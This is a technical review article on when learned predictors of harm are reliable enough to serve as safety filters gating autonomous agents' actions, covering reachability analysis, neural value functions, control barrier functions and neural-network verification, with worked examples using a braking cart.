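# When Is a Learned Predictor of Future Harm Reliable Enough to Gate an Agent's Actions?

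## What a gate on actions does and how it can fail

A gate checks each action an autonomous agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and accepts the action, alters it or replaces it with something safer. Control engineers call this a safety filter, and aerospace engineers usually call it run time assurance. The agent may be a robot, a car, an aircraft or a program built on a language model. Some gates rely on a verified bound, which is a limit that engineers have proved for every case within a stated model of the system. Others rely on a predictor trained on data to recognise actions that lead to harm. Because a single wrong acceptance could kill someone, engineers need to know how reliable a trained predictor must be before they let it decide which actions go through, and what evidence would show that it is that reliable.

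The question arises because proofs need a model, and a good model is not always available. Where engineers know the physics, model-based gates can work very well. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A gate called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). It could do this because its designers knew how an F-16 flies and had a digital map of the terrain.

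*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, reviews the main families of model-based gate and notes that all of them need a mathematical description of how the system evolves. Deriving and verifying this description is among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, points out that for some applications a model from physical principles may not exist, or may miss the complicated part of the dynamics.

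Homes are one setting without a usable model. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can keep its arm well clear of the pitcher and still drag the pitcher off the table. A model that tracks only the arm and the obstacles around it would miss this danger because it leaves out the cord. The problem is worse for a software agent about to delete a folder, since there are no equations of motion for an office. In settings like these, a learned predictor may be the only gate available.

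### The parts of a gate

Several research communities have worked on gates under different names and have occasionally reinvented each other's methods. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) puts these methods into one framework, in which every gate has a monitor, an intervention rule and a backup policy (called a "fallback" in the paper).

The monitor can check the proposed action by evaluating a function such as the safety value, which is positive while the system can still avoid failure and negative once it cannot. It can instead simulate taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy, and check whether the system ends up somewhere safe.

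The intervention rule determines what happens when an action fails the check. The crudest rule switches to the backup policy, while a gentler one looks for the passing action closest to the one proposed. Switching can make control alternate between the original and backup policies near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues note that this wears out actuators and gives passengers an abrupt ride.

The backup policy is what the agent does instead when the gate refuses an action. For example, a car brakes, a fixed-wing aircraft flies a holding circle, and a software agent stops and asks a person.

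Hsu and colleagues prove that these parts, if they fit together correctly, keep the system safe for all time *whatever* the agent proposes. The condition on the monitor is strict. It may pass an action only if the system is not in failure now, and only if the backup policy could keep it out of failure from whatever state comes next, under every disturbance the model allows. With a switching rule the argument is then short:

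1. The system starts in a state that the backup policy can handle.
2. If the gate accepts an action, the system lands in another such state, because that is exactly what the monitor checked.
3. If the gate refuses, the backup policy acts, and a policy that can keep the system safe for good leaves it in a state where this is still true.

So every step, like the first, begins with the backup policy available. The gate only has to keep it available and may never use it.

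Much of this argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how the agent works, so engineers can swap in a bigger neural network without redoing the proof. But it does require that the backup still works after any action that passes the check. With a verified monitor, this requirement holds in every state the model covers. A safety critic is a function learned from data that scores how likely, or how close, future failure is after a given action. If a critic replaces the monitor, the requirement holds when the critic is right but may fail when it is wrong. Hsu and colleagues write that gates using neural-network critics in this way "come with no guarantees".

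### Failure set, safe set and hazard

Suppose a cart is 12 m from a wall and rolling towards it at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed. The agent proposes how hard to accelerate or brake, the gate checks the proposal, and the backup policy is full braking.

The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm, which the system must never enter. For the cart, these are the states in which it has reached the wall. The *safe set* contains the states from which some allowed behaviour avoids the failure set for the whole period under consideration. Some states usually belong to neither set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Wabersich and colleagues describe how a vehicle gets into such a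 state. If the steering is wrong for a fraction of a second in a bend, the car does not leave the road at once, but it may reach a point where it can no longer avoid doing so. A gate must therefore do more than check whether the next state is harmful.

A *hazard* is a proposed action that would lead out of the safe set if the gate accepted it. Safety engineers usually use the word more broadly. For instance, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines a hazard as any condition that may cause harm. The narrower sense is more useful here because a gate acts on proposals, so we have to count proposals.

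All of these definitions assume that somebody has written down the right failure set, which can be the weak point in open settings. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot running CORE, a system that infers navigation rules from camera images and then enforces them. The remaining failures all came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. In the lamp example, a gate with a flawless monitor for arm collisions would still let the pitcher fall.

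### Misses, refusals and bad backups

The *miss rate* (false-negative rate) is the share of hazards that the gate accepts, and the *refusal rate* (false-positive rate) is the share of safe actions that it refuses. The two rates have different denominators. If one proposal in 100 is a hazard and the gate refuses 1% of safe actions, about half of its refusals are mistakes, even if it catches every hazard.

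The developers of Auto GCAS treated wrong refusals as more than an inconvenience. They ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance, and that one pilot expected a single false pull-up to make pilots switch it off. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had them fly at the ground and recover when they stopped feeling comfortable. The developers then decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In a lift, by contrast, failing to notice a person between the doors is much worse than a false alarm that makes someone take the stairs.

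Industrial plants have the same problem with safeguards that trip when there is no danger. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020), Ye warns that frequent false trips erode operators' trust until they bypass the safeguard, and that every restart is another chance for human error. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe how, after a false trip of a railway signalling system, staff control the trains manually until they have a full overview, and are more likely to let two trains onto the same section of track in the meantime.

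A refusal also gives control to the backup policy, which can itself cause harm. Even stopping a robot arm can do so. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees.

In a much worse case in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the person about 20 feet, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). Pulling over was the car's automatic response to a collision. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says this response could increase the risk of injury when the car should stay where it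 is.

### Adding up the accidents

A gate can therefore let an accident happen by accepting a hazard, or bring one about by refusing an action and handing over to a backup policy that fails. To a first approximation:

**accidents per action ≈ (share of proposals that are hazards × miss rate) + (share of proposals refused × failure rate of the backup policy)**

Suppose 1% of proposals are hazards, the gate misses 5% of them, and the backup policy is perfect. The second term is then zero and the first is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Over 1,000 actions, which a software agent can complete in an afternoon, the expected number of accidents is 0.5. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000, or about 39%, even though the gate stops 95% of hazards.

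The first term is a standard calculation in process safety. For a safeguard that seldom has to act, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the frequency of hazardous events by multiplying the rate of demands on the safeguard by its average probability of failing on demand. The reciprocal of that probability is the risk reduction factor. A 5% miss rate gives a factor of 20, whereas a safeguard at the second of the industry's four integrity levels must achieve between 100 and 1,000.

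A silently jammed valve is a random fault, unrelated to the emergency that exposes it, whereas a learned monitor fails on particular inputs and will probably fail again if the same input recurs. If misses cluster in this way, the expected number of accidents is still 0.5, but the 39% no longer holds because it assumed that misses were independent. Some deployments would have several accidents and others none.

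The second term, accidents caused by the backup policy, can exceed the first. With the same 1% of hazards and 5% miss rate, suppose the gate also refuses 2% of safe actions and the backup policy fails once in every 200 uses. The gate then refuses about 2.9% of all proposals, which adds 0.15 accidents per 1,000 actions to the 0.5 from missed hazards, for a total of 0.65. Now suppose a stricter gate misses only 1% of hazards but refuses 20% of safe actions. Accepted hazards then cause 0.1 accidents per 1,000 actions and the backup policy causes 1.04, so the total rises to 1.14 even though the gate misses fewer hazards.

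The formula is rough. It counts every accepted hazard as an accident, although a system outside its safe set sometimes avoids one. It also treats the backup policy's failure rate as constant, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why that can be wrong. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, records that Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Asking a person is a decent backup policy when one car needs help, but it gets worse when a shared cause such as a blackout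 leads many cars to request help at once.

### What stands behind the numbers

The calculation above assumed a 5% miss rate. For a real gate, the miss rate needs support, which can be a proof, a probability bound or a measured record.

A proof covers every case within a stated model, including the worst disturbance that the model permits. If the model is right, the miss rate is zero. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. A proof establishes the conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not occur, and the operator must keep the system within them. Hsu and colleagues seem right to call it a misinterpretation when people complain, as they commonly do, that proofs aim at absolute safety, which nobody can deliver.

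A probability bound limits how often failures happen, provided that new cases arise as the bound assumes, for instance as independent draws from a fixed distribution. A bound on coverage, for example, limits how often a statistical guarantee fails to hold in new cases. Even when the assumptions are true, failures can occur at the permitted rate, and the bound doesn't identify which cases will fail. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about it for cars, because a car could fail *every time* in some rare condition and still count as statistically safe. The assumptions can also be wrong. Schoellig and colleagues warn that the uncertainty estimates from Bayesian linear regression, a common way of learning a model, become overconfident if the designer chose the wrong basis functions.

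Without any bound on its failures, a gate has only a measured record, which is a count of its failures on some set of cases. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is also this kind of measurement unless a further argument extends it to new cases. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts methods a little differently, into those that guarantee a constraint, those that satisfy it with a given probability, and those that only encourage it. Encouragement describes how the designer trained the system, so someone still has to test how often it fails.

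At first, the only evidence that most learned gates work is their measured performance. For model-free reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Measured results can still be strong. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a gate together with a learned model of the dynamics, and requires the gate to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. On two simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a walking robot, this method cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. This is good evidence that it beats the alternatives on those tasks, but it sets no upper limit on the miss rate anywhere else.

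## Computing the worst case with reachability analysis

To guarantee a miss rate of zero, engineers need to know whether failure is still avoidable from each state the system could enter. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing this. Its inputs are a model of the system, the limits on the controls, a bound on disturbances such as wind, and the failure set. Its output is the safety value of every state and the control action that best preserves it.

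### The safety value as the outcome of a game

The method first assigns each state a margin, usually its distance from the edge of the failure set, counted as negative inside the set. For the cart, the margin is its distance from the wall.

The calculation then treats the future as a game in which the controller acts to keep the margin large and the disturbance acts to make it small. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that the disturbance has an advantage because it can respond at once to whatever the controller does, although it cannot foresee the controller's later choices. Real wind does not respond to a pilot, but a guarantee has to cover every wind the model allows, including the one that happens to be worst for the manoeuvre the pilot has chosen.

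The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the system reaches from there under the best control and the worst disturbance. The cart so far has no disturbance, and its best control is full braking. From speed v, with deceleration a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so

**safety value = distance − v²/(2a) = 12 − 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 m**

The cart can still stop, with 2 m to spare.

### Working backward from the end

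Most systems have no such formula, and engineers compute the value by working backward in time. Write g(x) for the margin in state x, and f(x, u, d) for the state that follows one time step later under control u and disturbance d. At the final step H there is no future left to consider, so the value is just the margin. At every earlier step k,

**Vₖ(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) }**

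In words, the value is either the margin now or the value of the next state under best play, whichever is smaller.

The cart starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s. With one-second steps, full braking takes it to 4.5 m and 5 m/s, and then to rest at 2 m. The value at rest is 2. One second earlier it is the smaller of 4.5 and 2, and at the start it is the smaller of 12 and 2, so it is 2 at both steps. If the cart coasted for the first second instead, it would be 2 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where the value is −8, so the maximum over controls selects braking. A solver repeats this calculation for every state to find the best control at each one.

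A calculation with too few steps can miss a collision. Suppose the cart is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where its true value is −1. Looking only one second ahead gives +1.5, because after a second of braking the cart has not yet hit the wall. Hsu and colleagues note that the values typically stop changing after finitely many steps, and are then valid for all future time.

The *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which the worst disturbance can force a failure at some moment within the horizon, and the safe set is everything outside it. A gate needs the tube because the narrower *backward reachable set* contains only the states from which failure can occur at exactly the final moment. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. If they pass too close after two minutes but are well apart after five, their starting state is in the five-minute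 tube but may not be in the five-minute set.

### The gate

Once the values have been computed, Hsu and colleagues' gate accepts a proposed action if the value of the next state is at least zero under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the control that maximises that value.

Suppose the gate checks the cart every tenth of a second while the agent keeps proposing to coast. The first proposal would leave the cart 11 m from the wall with a value of 1 m, so the gate accepts it. The next would leave it at 10 m with a value of zero. From there the cart can stop only with its bumper against the wall, which counts as failure.

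So whether a state with a value of zero is safe depends on whether touching the boundary counts as failure. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show that when it does, the safe set contains only states with strictly positive value. They also found that a standard version of the theorem omits the condition that the effects available to the disturbance must form a convex set (roughly, one without gaps). Without this condition, some states with a value of zero are safe and others are not.

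They add that this need not worry practitioners, who usually keep a buffer anyway. For example, when Wabersich and colleagues computed the safe set of an inverted pendulum, they counted a state as safe only if its value was at least 0.02, to allow for numerical error. The computation used a grid of 101 by 201 points and took about a minute on a laptop.

### What the verification covers

Now suppose the ground is wet and the brakes can slow the cart at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s takes 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m, and the wall is 12 m away. The true safety value is −0.5 m, so nothing can prevent the collision. But the gate's model still uses the braking figure for dry ground, so the gate computes a value of +2 m and lets the cart coast. The error is in the model's braking figure, not in the calculation.

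Engineers could have covered this case by treating the loss of up to 1 m/s² of braking as a disturbance. The computed value would then have been −0.5 m, and the gate would have started braking while the cart still had room to stop. However, the gate would also refuse more actions. On dry ground, it would not let a cart at 10 m/s come closer than 12.5 m, although the cart could safely coast to just over 10 m.

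A very generous bound on the disturbance quickly becomes useless. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model in which the disturbance can put the system into any state is consistent with every possible record of the system's behaviour. Under such a model, no state is safe.

The gate also needs accurate information about the current state. If the cart is moving at 11 m/s when its sensor reads 10, it needs 12.1 m to stop and again can't stop in time. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements of the state throughout their review, as most of this literature does. A more cautious gate can track every state consistent with its measurements and accept an action only if it is safe from all of them. Delays matter too, because if the brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the model assumes, the cart uses up its entire 2 m margin before it begins to slow.

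The braking figure, the disturbance bound and the measured speed are inputs to the proof, so evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, such as brake tests on wet ground.

### The cost of a grid

A computer cannot store a value for each of infinitely many states, so standard solvers store values only at points on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the cart's two dimensions need 10,000 points. Six dimensions need 10¹² points, and at four bytes each, the values for a single moment take up about four terabytes. A quadrotor model with 13 dimensions would need 10²⁶ points.

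*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five dimensions and reports that attempts at seven used grids so coarse that numerical errors quickly accumulated. Faster computers have barely raised this limit, since each extra dimension multiplies the computation by 100. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) still describes grids as accurate below about six dimensions and intractable above that.

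Sometimes better coordinates reduce the number of variables enough. Two aircraft flying at fixed speeds and the same altitude have six state variables between them, but a collision depends only on their relative position and heading, which take three. A more general approach is *decomposition*, which splits a system into smaller ones and solves each separately. This works well when the parts do not affect each other, but it can be dangerous when they do. With three vehicles, engineers often solve the problem for each pair and combine the results. Bansal and Tomlin show that the combined result labels states as safe where a vehicle can escape its pursuer only by hitting the third vehicle.

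*Set-based over-approximation* errs in the other direction. It encloses every state the system could reach from its current state in a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid or a polytope, and checks whether that shape touches the failure set. If the cart's brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², full braking from 10 m/s stops it in 10 to 12.5 m. The wall at 12 m lies inside this interval, so the check fails. These methods scale to very large affine systems, whose rates of change are linear in the state plus a constant. Bansal and Tomlin cite a verification of such systems with up to a billion dimensions. For nonlinear systems, the shapes can grow so large that the gate refuses nearly every action.

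### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, the method that Bansal and Tomlin introduced, stores the value in a neural network instead of a grid. The network takes a state and a time and returns a value. Unlike a safety critic that learns from experience without a model, it needs no record of past failures, because its training signal is an equation built from the known dynamics. When the time steps shrink to zero, the backward recursion becomes

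**min { ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), g(x) − V } = 0**

where f now gives the rate of change of the state. The expression before the comma is the rate at which the value changes under best play, and g(x) − V is the gap between the current margin and the value. Neither may be negative, and at least one must be zero everywhere. The cart's formula passes this test. During full braking, its distance from the wall and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the value stays constant.

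To train the network, the researchers pick about 65,000 random states at a time, measure how far the equation's left-hand side is from zero, and adjust the network to reduce this error, called the *residual*. They begin at the final time, where the value equals the margin, and gradually work backward. Because the equation contains slopes as well as values, they use a network built from sine functions. With more common activation functions, the error was about ten times larger.

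In the three-dimensional two-aircraft problem, DeepReach put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary after 16 hours of training on one GPU. The six-dimensional version took an hour longer and was about as accurate. Bansal and Tomlin also solved a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road. They had no exact solution for either, so they showed example trajectories.

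Several groups have since tried to make such networks more accurate. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) adds training examples from a planner that simulates many possible trajectories. MADR (2025) extends this approach to adversarial disturbances.

Two methods return to the step-by-step recursion. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network for each slice of time and uses the lower of two value estimates so that errors tend towards caution. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses no slopes in training. Instead, it sets each control to its minimum and its maximum and compares the values of the resulting states.

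*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training penalty to push the network towards a value slightly below the true one, because a value that is too low causes only unnecessary refusals.

| System | Dimensions | Error measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, joint coordinates | 6 | Share of unsafe states labelled safe | DeepReach 1.2%, MADR 2.0%, ConDR 0.06% | Givens and colleagues |
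| Quadrotor | 13 | Share of states labelled safe from which the method's own controller failed | DeepReach 3.7%, planner-guided DeepReach 0.14%, Contract2Reach 0.24% | Lee and colleagues |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | Share of states labelled safe from which the method's own controller failed | DeepReach 6.6%, planner-guided DeepReach 0.25%, Contract2Reach 3.0% | Lee and colleagues |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | Share of unsafe states labelled safe | Planner-guided DeepReach 2.6%, gradient-free method 2.3% | Feng and colleagues |
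| Publisher and subscribers | 80 | Share of unsafe states labelled safe | Planner-guided DeepReach 2.1%, gradient-free method 2.1% | Feng and colleagues |

These figures are impressive next to a six-dimensional limit, but the analysis could be much harder for a robot whose 80 variables all affect each other. The publisher-subscriber system has one uncontrolled variable that influences many controlled ones. Researchers know the right answer in 80 dimensions because the system splits into small parts.

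The percentages also have different denominators. Planner-guided DeepReach scores 0.25% in one study of the 40-dimensional system and 2.6% in the other, at least partly because one divides by the states labelled safe and the other by the states that are unsafe. Feng and colleagues report an extreme case from the narrow road. They started 100,000 simulations from states that were safe by construction, and their controller failed in 286. Every failure came from a state the network had labelled safe, so the false-safe rate by their definition was 286/286, or 100%.

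On the same road, planner-guided DeepReach succeeded in 2.5% of the simulations, compared with 99.7% for the new method. When Lee and colleagues applied the original DeepReach to a drone moving vertically, a problem small enough to check on a grid, it labelled nearly the whole state space safe, but 81% of those states led to failure. An error rate measured on one system is therefore weak evidence about the error rate on another, even when the method is the same.

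A predictor with a low average error rate can also be wrong in the states where the gate is used. Lee and colleagues examined 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-dimensional problem. Planner-guided DeepReach had the best overall accuracy, but its boundary had the wrong number of separate curves on 72% of the slices, and it produced no boundary on 9%. Those slices occupy a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so the errors barely affect the average, but a system operating in one of them would encounter the errors constantly.

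### Why the neural solution is not a proof

A solution supports a proof because it satisfies the equation at every state. Training a network only makes the residual small on average over random samples. Wherever the network's value is too high, the gate may accept a hazard. The backup policy comes from the slopes of the same network, so one error can corrupt both the check and the recovery. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged from the start that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult.

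Givens and colleagues tested the networks as gates in the six-dimensional aircraft problem, starting from states that were actually safe and using a pursuer trained to cause collisions. The aircraft collided in 16% of runs without a gate, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR, even though ConDR had labelled only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe. One likely reason is that the pursuer drives the system towards the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where small errors matter most, whereas random sampling mostly tests states far from it.

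ConDR's deliberate caution helps when the model is wrong. In a further test, the pursuer was faster and the evader slower than the gate's model assumed. Networks trained with a larger safety margin tolerated a larger mismatch, and collisions increased only once the mismatch grew beyond about the size of the margin. However, a larger margin also made the computed safe set less accurate.

Feng and colleagues used a similar allowance on a physical model car, training against sideways drift and weakened controls. With the gate, the car completed ten laps without a collision, despite a delay of about 50 milliseconds and other differences from the simulator. It collided three times on the first lap without the gate.

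An imperfect network can still support a safety proof. Givens and colleagues show that if the network's value never exceeds the current margin, and if it violates the equation in the dangerous direction by at most δ at every state and time, then the value is too high by at most δ times the horizon. For the cart, a violation of at most 0.1 m/s over three seconds would make the value at most 0.3 m too high, so a gate that required the network's value to exceed 0.3 m would be safe again.

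δ is hard to establish for every state. ConDR's design ensures that the value never exceeds the margin, but its designers could only estimate δ from 200,000 random samples. These samples support a statistical statement about 99% of the sampled distribution, through a technique that *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) had applied to simulated trajectories. A proof would also have to bound violations in the remaining 1%, which could be any size.

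## Control barrier functions and the verification of learned ones

The reachability gate lets the cart coast until its safety value is almost zero, then brakes as hard as it can. A gate built on a *control barrier function* starts braking earlier and more gently. Engineers also don't need to compute the exact safety value of every state. They need only one function h that is negative throughout the failure set and that the available controls can always keep from falling below zero. The states where h is at least zero may be only part of the safe set, but the system can stay within them indefinitely.

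### Limiting how fast the barrier can fall

The gate enforces one condition at every moment:

**rate of change of h ≥ −αh**

Here α is a positive constant with units of 1/s. When h is large, far from danger, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does. If h always fell at the maximum permitted rate, it would decay exponentially, so h at time t is at least h(0) × e^(−αt). If h starts at 2 m and α is 1/s, h is at least about 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three, and it never becomes negative.

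The cart's safety value, distance − v²/(2a), can serve as h. Let u be the cart's acceleration, which is negative during braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so h changes at rate −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

**u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)**

When the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², h is 2 m. With α = 1 per second, its acceleration can be at most 5 × (2/10 − 1) = −4 m/s², so it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder.

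The reachability gate would safely let the cart coast for another tenth of a second here, so gentler braking comes with a higher refusal rate. The designer can adjust this tradeoff by changing α. With α = 5 per second, the limit at this point is zero and the cart may coast. Larger values delay the intervention further and make it more abrupt.

The condition also applies outside the permitted region. Wabersich and colleagues point out that if a disturbance pushes h below zero, −αh becomes positive, so the condition requires h to increase. This cannot help the cart, which will hit the wall whatever it does once h is negative. But it can help a system whose h marks out only part of the safe set, because that system can cross the boundary and still be able to return.

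### Changing the action as little as possible

The condition determines which actions are acceptable, and the gate then picks the acceptable action closest to the agent's proposal:

**minimise (u − u_proposed)² over the allowed controls, subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −αh**

If the agent proposes to coast at 12 m, the gate applies −4 m/s². If the agent proposes −4.5, the gate leaves it alone.

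This is trivial with one control, but a drone has four rotors, and many combinations of thrust may satisfy the condition. In many mechanical systems, the state's rate of change is a term linear in the controls plus a term that doesn't depend on them. The condition is then linear in u, and the problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which a small computer can solve at every control step. Wabersich and colleagues describe such gates on a robot arm in an industrial kitchen, an automated semitrailer truck, and a racing drone that had to stay inside a geofence at 100 km/h.

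### When the controls are too weak

The formula for the cart's h includes the stopping distance, so the gate never requires more than full braking as long as h is at least zero. With other choices of h, the gate can require more braking than the cart can produce.

Suppose the designer sets h = distance. The distance shrinks at rate v no matter what the brakes are doing at that instant, so u does not appear in the condition and the gate has nothing to adjust. The usual remedy is a *high-order* barrier, which applies the condition twice. With α = 1 per second, the first application requires the cart to stay at least one second from the wall at its current speed. The designer then applies the condition again to this requirement, written as a new barrier h = distance − v × (1 s), whose rate of change depends on braking.

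At 12 m and 10 m/s, the new h is again 2 m. It changes at rate −v − u, so the condition becomes u ≤ 2 − 10 = −8. The brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so no available action satisfies the condition, although the cart could stop with 2 m to spare. The one-second rule therefore does not define a valid control barrier function with these brakes.

Many implementations keep the optimiser from crashing by adding a *slack variable*, which lets the program violate the condition for a penalty. In this example, the program would brake at 5 m/s² and report a shortfall of 3. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) use slack this way in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* and state that it is a diagnostic, not a certificate. Once the slack is above zero, the exponential bound on h no longer applies. Wabersich and colleagues still considered how to find barrier functions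 that respect control limits an open research question.

### Allowing for model error

A *robust* barrier function allows for the largest model error that the designer thinks possible, as the disturbance bound does in reachability analysis. Suppose again that the brakes may deliver up to 1 m/s² less than the gate commands. The designer then bases the barrier on the braking that remains in the worst case, h = distance − v²/(2 × 4), and lowers the limit on u by the possible shortfall:

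**u ≤ 4(αh/v − 1) − 1**

At a distance of 14 m and a speed of 10 m/s, this h is 1.5 m, and with α = 1 per second the gate must command at least 4.4 m/s² of braking. The original gate would have required 3 m/s².

The designer has to make both changes. If the designer lowered the limit but kept the old h, the gate would require exactly 5 m/s² of braking at 12 m, which it can still command. If the brakes then fell short by the full 1 m/s², the gate would require more than 5 m/s² a moment later.

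The guarantee holds only if the shortfall never exceeds 1 m/s². Kushwaha and Biron estimate their bound on model error from data. They fit a linear model to a transformed version of the state, measure its prediction errors on held-out runs, and use a high quantile of those errors as the safety margin. Some errors exceed this margin by construction, so it cannot support a proof for every case.

In simulation, their gate allowed no violations on a cart balancing a pole. It did worse on two running robots, where the prediction errors were large and the controls often could not satisfy the tightened condition. Engineers can compute the margin before they train the agent, so a large margin gives early warning that the gate will not work well.

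### Barriers represented by neural networks

Finding h by hand is easy for a cart but much harder when many variables interact. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the main automatic alternative, sum-of-squares programming, generally works only when the dynamics and the barrier are polynomials. Neural networks don't have this restriction, so many researchers now train one to represent h.

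Their training procedure samples states and penalises the network for three kinds of mistake:

- h is not clearly positive at a state outside the failure set.
- h is not clearly negative at a state inside it, with extra weight on the worst cases.
- Even the best available control would let h fall faster than −αh.

These penalties conflict at states where failure is already unavoidable, because h should be negative there but the first penalty pushes it up. Vertovec and colleagues therefore train in two phases, a process they call "somewhat heuristic". They first train the network to separate the failure set from all other states, then gradually add the third penalty.

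A training loss of zero would not prove that a network meets its requirements at the states between the samples. Suppose the network violates a requirement in a region that takes up one ten-millionth of the volume, and training uses a million random states. The chance that any sample lands in that region is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%, so training would miss the violation about nine times out of ten. More samples would shrink the regions likely to be missed, but no finite number of samples can rule out a violation unless something else limits how the network behaves between them.

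### Checking every state

A verifier has to rule out two kinds of counterexample. One is a state in the failure set where h is at least zero. The other is a state where h is at least zero but no allowed control satisfies the barrier condition. If neither exists, the network is a control barrier function for the model that the verifier used. Within that model, the exponential bound applies to the network as it does to the cart's formula, even though the network came from heuristic training.

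To use a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, the engineer writes the network, the dynamics and the description of a counterexample as one set of logical constraints. The solver then either finds a state that satisfies them all or proves that there is none. This is difficult because the number of cases can be very large. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of neuron, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU therefore has two linear cases, and a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations.

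### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

The best-known early test of such a solver involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers had stored the scores behind this advice in a table of more than 2 GB. This was too large for some avionics, so they trained 45 prototype neural networks, totaling under 3 MB, to replace it. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

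Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that delays splitting each ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible and so avoids splitting many of them. They used it to check ten properties, some on dozens of networks and others on only one.

The solver proved two of the properties on all 42 networks tested. Under these properties, a network will not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and either approaching or flying away more slowly than the aircraft itself. The solver also proved four properties on single networks. One of these is that the network will output a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Some of these proofs took more than a day.

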